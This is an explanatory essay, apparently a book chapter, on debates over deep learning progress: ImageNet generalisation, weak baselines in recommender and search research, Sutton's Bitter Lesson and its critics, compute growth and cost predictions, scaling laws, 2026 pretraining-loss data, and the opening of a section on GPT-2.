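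Turning an object by about 8 to 10 degrees was sometimes enough to make the network misclassify it. Over 99% of the poses that fooled it also fooled two other networks trained on ImageNet, so the problem was not unique to one network. Alcorn and colleagues found similar errors in real photographs of overturned vehicles and other unusual scenes. Training on the strange poses did not help much with new objects of the same kinds.

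The 3% figure probably makes the network look worse than it was. The random poses placed some objects far from the camera and others extremely close to it, and Alcorn and colleagues describe many, but not all, of the misread images as recognisable to people. The network's typical confidence was also lower when it was wrong (0.21) than when it was right (0.41). Still, a driver would recognise an overturned bus, and the finding is a good example of failure outside the training data, since photographs of upside-down buses are rare.

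Networks might fail even on ordinary photographs, which would be more troubling. Researchers had been testing their systems on the same ImageNet pictures for years and keeping whatever worked best. Some of the apparent progress could have come from fitting those particular pictures, much as a student might do well by practising on old exam papers that the teacher reuses. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and had crowd workers select them under nearly the same instructions.

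Every network did worse on the new pictures, typically losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a more lenient measure, which counts a network as right if any of its top five guesses is correct, the loss equalled about five years of progress.

However, the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted a network's new score from its old one:

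new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test corresponded, on average, to 1.11 points on the new one, so later networks tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones. If the networks had merely been fitting the old pictures, the later ones should have lost more. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old test to 44.0% on the new one. The best network of 2018 was 26.4 points ahead of it on the old test and 28.2 points ahead on the new one, so the progress since 2012 carried over to new pictures.

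Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were only slightly harder. When they instead chose the pictures that crowd workers had most often agreed on, the average score rose to about 2 points above the original. Minor decisions about which pictures to include could therefore change scores by 14 points, even when every picture was correctly labelled. This undermines claims that networks had matched human vision, because those claims rested on a difference of a few points on one set of pictures. It does not support the idea that researchers had overestimated how fast the field was improving.

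### Gains over weak competitors

ImageNet, one of the most closely watched tests in AI, had public rankings and standard rules. Results were less reassuring in fields where researchers chose their own comparisons.

Recommender systems suggest films, songs or articles to people based on what they have liked before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 deep learning methods for this task from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the published results for only 7, usually because the code or data for the others was missing. They then compared those 7 with simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes liked, and the simple methods often beat 6 of them. The remaining one was clearly better than the simplest methods but did not consistently beat a well-adjusted linear model, which scores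 each item using a weighted sum.

Some methods did worse than a list of the most popular items, identical for every user. In one test, a system had to put an item that a user had actually chosen among its top five suggestions. A neural method from 2018 succeeded 42% of the time and the popularity list 54%, a comparison missing from the original paper. Another method had beaten its competitors by a wide margin on its inventors' own split of the data into training and test sets. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, which is how the inventors' paper described the split, the method lost to the popularity list on five of six measures.

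They called the result "phantom progress". Nearly every method has settings that need adjusting, and researchers tended to adjust their own carefully and their competitors' carelessly or not at all. Later researchers then compared their networks with these weak earlier networks and reported a further improvement. A larger study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

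Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, made a similar complaint about search engines. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) compared the results of two recent papers on neural search with those of a keyword method that was essentially decades old. The method searches once, takes some characteristic words from the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. Lin adjusted its settings thoroughly and tested it on a standard collection of news articles. He measured the results by average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant articles move towards the top of the list.

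The better network in the first paper scored 0.2971, and Lin's keyword method scored 0.2973. In the second paper, the best network scored 0.272 and the keyword method 0.299, although Lin acknowledged that the paper's main experiments used a different collection. He did not accuse anyone of cheating, but suspected that researchers had little incentive to improve a competing method when doing so would make their own results less impressive. He limited his complaint to searches without large records of users' clicks, and said that neural networks had brought clear gains in many other language tasks.

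Two papers are a small sample, so *Critically Examining the “Neural Hype”* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which Lin co-wrote, examined 109 papers with results on the same collection. It found no upward trend in scores since 2005, and the best score dated from 2009. Eight of the 18 neural papers (44%) and 28 of the 91 others (31%) had compared their method with a baseline that scored below the median system from a 2004 contest. The habit was therefore older than deep learning and only somewhat more common among its users. Yang and colleagues also added five neural methods to Lin's keyword search, and one of them improved its score significantly, from 0.3033 to 0.3152.

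Results like these directly support the exaggeration claim. They also give some support to the slowdown claim, because a field can keep announcing improvements without making progress. But Lin's own field soon did progress. In December 2019, a year after his complaint, he published *The neural hype, justified!*, where he wrote that he wanted to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". Keyaki's Japanese summary of the column, *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* (2022), explains that BERT had changed Lin's mind. Lin now accepted that BERT and similar models had improved search substantially, and he thanked Google for giving them away.

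*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey that Lin wrote with two colleagues, describes a problem that keyword search had never solved. Someone looking for a "tragic love story" will miss Shakespeare's "star-crossed lovers" because the phrases share no words. Neural networks were supposed to match meanings instead, but the earlier ones had not learned enough about language from the small collections available to most researchers. BERT had learned from a huge amount of ordinary text before anyone trained it to search. However, Keyaki notes that it took 100 to 1,000 times as long as keyword search to answer a query.

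Lin's recantation did not change the evidence against the neural papers of 2018, which had compared their methods with weak competitors. A tuned keyword search still matched or beat those methods. Lin withdrew only his doubt that networks could do better. BERT persuaded him, even though in the same year it failed to tell who had called whom in the HANS test and relied on the word "not" to choose between arguments in another. BERT used shallow clues in these tests, but it could still greatly improve a search engine.

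## Does progress come from computing power or from built-in knowledge?

Lin's change of mind about search engines fits a pattern that Richard Sutton had described nine months earlier. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. On 13 March 2019 he posted a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that for 70 years researchers had tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems and had kept losing to simpler methods that used more computation. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied the following week that these methods still needed just as much human thought, but in a different place.

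### Sutton's argument

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and Sutton remembers them as poor losers who complained that "brute force" was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs searched on a large scale and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

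In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistics and far more calculation, and they won. In a talk on the bitter lesson, Rogers (2026) quotes Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, who joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Sutton's last example is computer vision, where researchers had once programmed systems to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Deep networks did much better without these instructions.

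Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers design for the computers they have, and on a fixed computer, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten. If expert knowledge improves a program as much as a tenfold increase in power would, today's simpler programs will catch up in five years.

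But cheap computation alone doesn't make the argument work. The program with the expert knowledge can run on the new computers too, and it stays ahead if it gains as much from them as its rival. Sutton's argument therefore also requires built-in knowledge to hinder progress. He says it tends to complicate programs in ways that make them worse at using extra computing power, and that researchers who spend years on one approach neglect the other. He grants that the two "need not run counter to each other", so this is a generalisation from history. His four cases are striking, but he chose them to illustrate the lesson, so they can't show how often it fails. Chess is also a mixed example. Learning played little part in the 1997 program, as Sutton notes, so people had to supply most of its method for judging positions.

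He advises researchers to work on search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He says they should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the world is too complex for anyone to write down, and should build in only methods for discovering such things. Marcus and Davis recommended nearly the opposite later that year in *Rebooting AI*.

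### Brooks and the hidden work

In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks made six objections, most of them about human work that he thought Sutton had failed to count. People designed the front end of the convolutional networks that label photographs so well, so that the networks can recognize an object anywhere in the picture. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. For most problems, people also have to choose the network's architecture and training method. Even the special chips that run trained networks efficiently depend on engineers working out which shortcuts are safe, and each chip suits only certain networks.

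Brooks also counted training data as human work. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and they see the same colours in sunlight and shade. The network lacked this ability, called *colour constancy*. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to solve the problem with a bigger training set, because people would have to collect and label the pictures. He considered that just as much a way of building in knowledge as programming colour constancy directly.

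That goes too far. Labelling a million road signs is a lot of work, but the labellers don't need to know how colour constancy works, and nobody has to write the theory into a program. This is the saving Sutton had in mind. Brooks's claim that the work has not disappeared is easier to defend.

Brooks also objected to the resources that deep learning requires. Like Marcus, he complained that networks needed far more examples than people do, and he added that only very large companies could pay for the training. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. A reader of his blog replied that people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill, while a network trains in hours or days. The reader had a point, since 10,000 hours at 20 watts comes to 200 kilowatt-hours, the same as 80 hours at 2,500 watts. Brooks answered that people need 10,000 hours to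 become experts, but children pick up many concepts in seconds.

Brooks added that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. People disputed separately whether computing power could keep growing, but if it could not, Sutton's main premise would fail. The rest of the complaint about cost does not contradict Sutton, who asked which methods end up performing best, not which are cheapest.

### Other replies

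Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, replied on Twitter that Sutton had drawn the wrong lesson from the failures. *A Turing Award for deep learning*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, quotes him describing ordinary research as "try many things and discard the 99% that fail". The surviving 1%, such as convolution, is also human knowledge, and Whiteson thought it as crucial to modern AI as computing power. Peike Li, writing later about this "sweet lesson", counts reinforcement learning itself among the human inventions.

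Whiteson's reply exposes a weakness in Sutton's lesson. If built-in ideas count as human knowledge when they fail and as general methods when they succeed, no result can refute him. Marcus had the same problem when he counted successful networks as symbol manipulation. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post suggested a better test, which is whether the built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The reader admitted that how to find such knowledge was not at all obvious.

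In *The Wrong Classroom*, Katherine Bailey (2019) questions what the successes proved. She points out that researchers had not taken up chess because they wanted a machine that won at chess. They had assumed that winning would require something like human intelligence, but search won without it. In speech and vision, by contrast, people wanted programs that could recognise words or objects. If the aim is general intelligence, her objection therefore weakens two of Sutton's four cases, but not speech and vision. Bailey also summarises a reply by Andy Kitchen, who thought that researchers should combine human ingenuity with massive computation to make systems that learn better ways of learning. This is close to Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery.

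Others thought Sutton had left out data. Floris den Hengst suggested that good data might matter at least as much as computation, and that the supply of useful data for some tasks might be naturally limited. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, who also posted a reply, discussed the relative importance of models, data and computation in TWIML AI's *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*. The question of data became far more important once companies were training language models on much of the internet.

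### What people build into a vision network

Sutton and Brooks both used convolutional networks as evidence, so they are a good test of the argument. Suppose a layer has to map the vertical edges in a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, and the map is the same size as the photograph. If we ignore the photograph's borders, the number of weights in the layer depends on what the engineer assumes.

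| Assumption | Weights |
|---|---|
| Any pixel may affect any point on the map | 100,000,000 |
| Only a patch of 3 by 3 pixels affects each point | 90,000 |
| Every patch uses the same weights | 9 |

People supplied both reductions, using their knowledge that nearby pixels belong together and that an edge is still an edge when it moves. They also chose the number of layers and labelled the photographs, but they left the nine numbers to training. One set that works has −1 throughout the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. On an evenly lit patch, the products cancel out and the total is 0. On a patch that is black (0) in the left and middle columns and white (1) in the right, the total is 3. Training finds filters like this one, along with many in later layers that nobody would have known how to write.

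The example supports Sutton on the filters and Brooks on the architecture. It also conflicts with Sutton's advice, because convolution builds in assumptions about space and symmetry, both of which he told researchers to leave out. Yet he listed convolution as part of a success. Either his advice was too strict or researchers would eventually have to drop convolution too.

Google's Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into patches and learns which of them should influence one another. Nottingham writes in *The bitter lesson six years on* that it overtook convolutional networks, which have assumptions about space built in, once it had trained on more than 300 million images, hundreds of times as many as the ImageNet contest had supplied. Yan points out in *Bias is the Absence of Data* that convolutional networks were still better with less data, and suggests thinking of a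 built-in assumption as a substitute for data. Brooks was therefore right that learning about space would take a lot of resources, but Sutton was right that it would eventually work better. People still had to invent the transformer, though, and Li notes that no design had beaten it in the previous three years when given the same computation.

Sutton's argument fits physics less well, because some physical symmetries are exact and researchers know them in advance. Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the bitter lesson applied more where people's knowledge of a subject was weak. The question is still open for networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned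 Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) asks whether to invest in building more physics into these networks or in more data and bigger models.

### From search and learning to "scale is all you need"

Sutton did not mention language models in the essay, though OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier. He later told Sequoia Capital that he had given a talk on the essay's subject a year before and was mostly reacting to his long experience of symbolic AI. His argument implies that a method's results today are a poor guide to how it will compare when computation is a hundred times cheaper, and that writing knowledge of the world into systems by hand is a poor long-term strategy. It does not imply that deep learning is sufficient for general intelligence or that enlarging existing systems will produce it, and it leaves plenty of room for new algorithms. Because "the long run" has no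 date, a few slow years would not refute the argument.

Many readers took a simpler message from Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". In November 2020, KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* described the lesson as sinking in among researchers. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) links the essay, perhaps through misinterpretation, to the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need". In 2026, a host of the Sequoia podcast, whose firm invests in AI companies, told Sutton that "bitter lesson pilled" might be the phrase she heard most in meetings.

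This reading is understandable, because language had long seemed to need symbols and grammar, and then language models did better than anything built by linguists. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it with Sutton in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because people wrote the text. He expected them to run short of such text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Brooks had made a similar complaint about training data in 2019, when Sutton was defending learning from huge training sets.

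Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and has no way to find out whether it said the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the program can check its beliefs against the results. Patel objected that companies were already adding reinforcement learning to language models, and that one had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of a step in a proof but has to discover the consequences of an action in the physical world.

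Patel also asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle prevents it, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero offer some support to both of them. AlphaGo started from human games and still became good enough to beat a world champion, but AlphaZero learned without them and was stronger. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not apply to the next 70 years.

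By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they were an "amazing scientific breakthrough" but covered only about a quarter of intelligence, and that their weights never change while people use them. One of the hosts mentioned a counterexample, a code-completion model from Cursor that learns from its users. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, accepted the counterexample but said that pooling data from thousands of people was an inefficient way to teach a model what one person wants. In June, The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reported his argument that such systems cannot evaluate their own results. That argument is limited to purely generative systems, and the leading models now also train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In July Sutton told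 the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the industry's focus on human data had disappointed him, but that the arrival of AI agents was a turning point.

That month Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton was leaving Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build systems that never stop learning. An ordinary network tends to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new. They want the system to learn a separate step size for each weight, so that a new example changes a few weights a lot and most of them very little. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because training uses up the variety that a network starts with. Sutton says the bitter lesson always allowed for such "fancy algorithms". Javed expects the results to be worse than those of existing systems before they get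 better, and Sutton acknowledged in a talk reported by ScienceNet that nobody could build the full design yet. He thought AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

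## Was the growth in computing power about to end?

Sutton's argument depended on computing power continuing to grow. It had grown very quickly since 2012, but mostly because companies were buying more chips for each experiment, which they couldn't do forever. Some critics thought the money was about to run out, and others thought the spending was already achieving very little.

### One graph, two readings

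On 16 May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the computation used to train about fifteen well-known systems. Their unit, the *petaflop/s-day*, is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. AlexNet, for example, trained on two chips for five or six days. Multiplying 2 chips by 0.00158 petaflops each, by 5.5 days, and by a third (because chips rarely run at full speed) gives about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's operations directly gave nearly the same answer.

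Training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the whole period. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many fields more compute seemed "to lead predictably to better performance". They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

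Piekniewski reprinted the graph later that month and said it indicated "the exact opposite" of good scaling. Two leading image networks, VGG and ResNet, had used only about ten times as much compute as AlexNet. He thought image classification had stopped benefiting from more compute by the time networks used a hundred times as much as AlexNet. The latest three points on the graph were game-playing programs, which could use so much compute only because a simulated game supplies endless data. He asked whether a network 1,000 times bigger than AlexNet was 1,000 times as capable, or even 100 times.

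The graph can't support either reading, because it shows how much compute researchers used but not how well their systems performed. On ImageNet, where Piekniewski saw saturation, the best network that Recht and colleagues tested made less than half as many errors as AlexNet. His standard was also too strict, since few technologies improve in proportion to the resources put into them. But he was right that simply enlarging AlexNet would not have produced these results. Researchers had redesigned the networks as they made them bigger, so the graph can't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

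### Pesenti's wall

Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, agreed that more compute still helped, but he worried about the cost. At VentureBeat's July conference, he said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). He expected their use of compute to keep growing, but more slowly, because growth of ten times a year was "just not possible".

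He was blunter in December, in an interview that Wired published as *Facebook's Head of AI Says the Field Will Soon ‘Hit the Wall’* (2019). Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* quotes him as saying that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. He said an experiment might cost seven figures at the time but would never cost nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that".

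Seven figures means at least $1 million. If costs grow tenfold a year, an experiment that costs $1 million in December 2019 would cost $10 million in 2020, $100 million (nine figures) in 2021 and $1 billion (ten figures) in 2022. His wall was therefore no more than two or three years away. This slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI had measured compute, not cost, and compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute halves every two years, the cost of an experiment rises about sevenfold a year and reaches $1 billion about six months later than it would at the tenfold rate.

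One of Pesenti's two predictions was that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year, and simple arithmetic is almost enough to show this. If the cost had kept rising at that rate until December 2026, the same experiment would now cost $10 trillion, or nearly $900 billion after allowing for cheaper chips.

The other prediction, that no company would pay hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for an experiment, depends on how much the experiment might earn. In OpenAI's post, Amodei and Hernandez had estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural network chips to run finished systems for customers, and could divert some of them to training. The trend might not last indefinitely, but Amodei and Hernandez thought it could continue for several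 more years with enough economic incentive.

### Energy and the price of accuracy

Some of the concern was about energy. In June 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. People remember it for the claim that training one AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. VentureBeat applied the figure to "systems like OpenAI's GPT-2", but Strubell and her colleagues had calculated it for Google's Evolved Transformer, a translation network designed by a program that trained and compared many candidates. They estimated that the entire search had emitted 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, compared with 126,000 for making an average American car and driving it over its lifetime. By their estimate, training BERT once emitted about 1,400 pounds, less than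 one passenger's share of a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

The figure for the search was also much too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the real emissions were 88 times lower, or about a twentieth of one car's. The search had used smaller networks and more efficient chips and data centres than Strubell's team assumed. Google stood to benefit from a lower number, but it also had the records of the search. Strubell and her colleagues wanted researchers to report how much computation their results had taken, and they worried that universities could no longer afford to take part. They were not predicting that the growth in computing power would end.

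Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, predicted an end to the growth in computing power. They started from the statistical result that prediction error falls, at best, with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Deep learning works best when the network has more weights than there are examples, so the network must also grow fourfold. The computation needed for training depends on the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data, so it grows 16-fold. Computation therefore rises with at least the fourth power of performance.

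A simulation in the same paper illustrates why flexible methods need so much data and computation. Only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model given just those ten reached a certain accuracy with 15 observations, while a model given all 1,000 needed 1,500. A standard technique for discarding useless factors cut this to 175, though it reduced computation much less. Another model, given nine of the right factors and one wrong one, improved quickly and then stopped, and the flexible model with the discarding technique eventually overtook it. Brooks and Sutton could each have used this example, since expert knowledge greatly reduced the data needed when it was right but limited the model's accuracy when it was slightly wrong.

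Thompson and colleagues then looked at real systems, using 1,058 papers from five fields. On ImageNet, compute had risen with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take 2⁹ = 512 times as much compute. They projected that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much and cost about $100 billion. They did not think anyone would pay this, so progress would stall unless researchers found far more efficient methods, within deep learning or outside it.

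The projection is fragile. The error has to shrink by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3⁹ is only about 1,800. Reaching 100,000 requires an exponent of about 14, which is what the team found with a cruder measure based on the number of processors and how long they ran. The uncertainty range for their main estimate of the exponent, 7 to 13.9, corresponds to 340 to 107,000 times as much compute. Their data also came from many teams using different designs, a problem Piekniewski had also noticed in OpenAI's graph.

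### The scaling laws

The way around this difficulty is to keep the design fixed, change only its size or the amount of data, and measure the error. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had done this in December 2017, five months before OpenAI's graph, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They tested networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In each field the error followed a *power law*, meaning that multiplying the data by a fixed amount always cut the error by the same percentage. The exponents ranged from 0.07, at which ten times as much data cuts the error by 15% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁷ = 0.85), to 0.35, at which it cuts the error by 55%. Better designs lowered the error but didn't seem to change the exponent.

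In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which gave a single formula relating a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. They fitted the formula to small networks and used it to predict the errors of larger ones, for images and text. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave a formula relating a language model's error to the amount of computation used to train it.

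Their measure of error was the *loss*, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss for that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", and averaging over a long text gives the model's loss. A lower number is better. When a model makes the best use of its compute, the law is

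L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵

where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. With C = 1, the loss is 2.66. The typical probability for the correct next piece of text is then e⁻²·⁶⁶, or 7%.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 26% |

The last two rows extend the formula well beyond the range of the experiments it was based on. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, used more than 3,600 petaflop/s-days and performed close to the formula's prediction. The formula must fail eventually, because no model can predict people's next words perfectly.

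Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The ninth-power rule of Thompson and colleagues is the same kind of formula with an exponent of 1/9, so halving the error takes only 512 times as much. The comparison is loose because errors on photographs and loss on text are different measures. The optimists had found that scaling was regular, even though it required enormous increases in compute. Some of the trends in the 2020 paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of the saturation that Piekniewski described, so a company could estimate a large model's loss before training it.

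The company could not estimate what a lower loss would be worth. A drop from 2.66 to 1.88 might have meant a slightly better autocomplete or a program that could write software. The effects of a lower loss are still hard to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

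### Slower growth and bigger budgets

Pesenti was right about the growth rate. On OpenAI's trend, compute in the largest training runs should have doubled more than ten times between 2018 and 2021. It doubled less than once, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, which concludes that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. Growth later picked up, but not to its old rate. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), Stanford's 2025 AI Index put the doubling time for notable models at about five months, which is about fivefold growth a year.

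Not every new flagship model has used more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that in 2025 OpenAI got large gains with relatively little compute from *post-training*, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, expected later models to use more compute again.

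The supply of chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while by using a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

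Pesenti was wrong about what companies could afford. In April 2023, less than four years after the interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which is nine figures. Companies seldom publish the cost of a single training run, but they can clearly afford ten figures. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and the facilities that go with it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $1 billion experiment would take up only about a tenth of that quarter's spending, which covers the whole company rather than one model. Pesenti had reasoned from what an experiment was worth to a company in 2019, before anyone had seen the results of a $100 million one.

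Deep learning itself also produced the efficiency that Thompson and colleagues asked for. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates for language models. Epoch's is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over six years, that is nine halvings, or a 512-fold reduction. The ninth-power rule happens to require 512 times as much compute to halve the error, so if the same rate applied to ImageNet, researchers could have halved the error in six years without any extra compute. Thompson and colleagues had allowed for algorithmic progress in one version of their analysis, at a slower rate of tenfold every three years, but doubted that it would help much with the very best results.

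### Loss in 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether the leading companies' models were still improving at prediction. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the models' loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. OpenAI measured the loss on code of its own that it had kept out of the training data.

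Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

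The slow years matter as much for the 2019 dispute as the fast ones. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast of diminishing returns from text prediction would have looked right for a while, at least at OpenAI. But the models still became far more capable, because OpenAI improved their post-training and taught them to reason at length before answering. From GPT-5.3 on, pretraining improved quickly as well.

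A scaling law alone does not explain the change. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the power law makes the loss fall by the same percentage every year, so the drop in points should gradually shrink. To make the drop seven times larger, OpenAI would need a burst of extra compute or much better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had both. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power. If so, the current pace is partly the result of catching up and may not last.

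The slow years could also be partly an illusion. Newer OpenAI models cut text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would understate their progress. Mowshowitz mentions this concern and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

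Raschka thinks the data confirm that pretraining has not reached a plateau, and would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates. OpenAI's 2018 graph showed compute and its 2026 graph shows performance, but neither shows both, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from more chips and how much came from better methods.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's figures, which also show the loss falling. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he warns that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

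## Was GPT-2 a step towards general intelligence?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, and people began arguing in earnest about what a model learns by predicting text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included samples of fluent prose generated by the full model, which OpenAI said it would not release because it was worried about misuse.

### What GPT-2 could do

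OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text. The text came from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, over ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Like BERT, it was a *transformer*, a network that learns which other words in a text to draw on when processing each word.

A person gives the program an opening, called a *prompt*. The program picks one of the likelier next words at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

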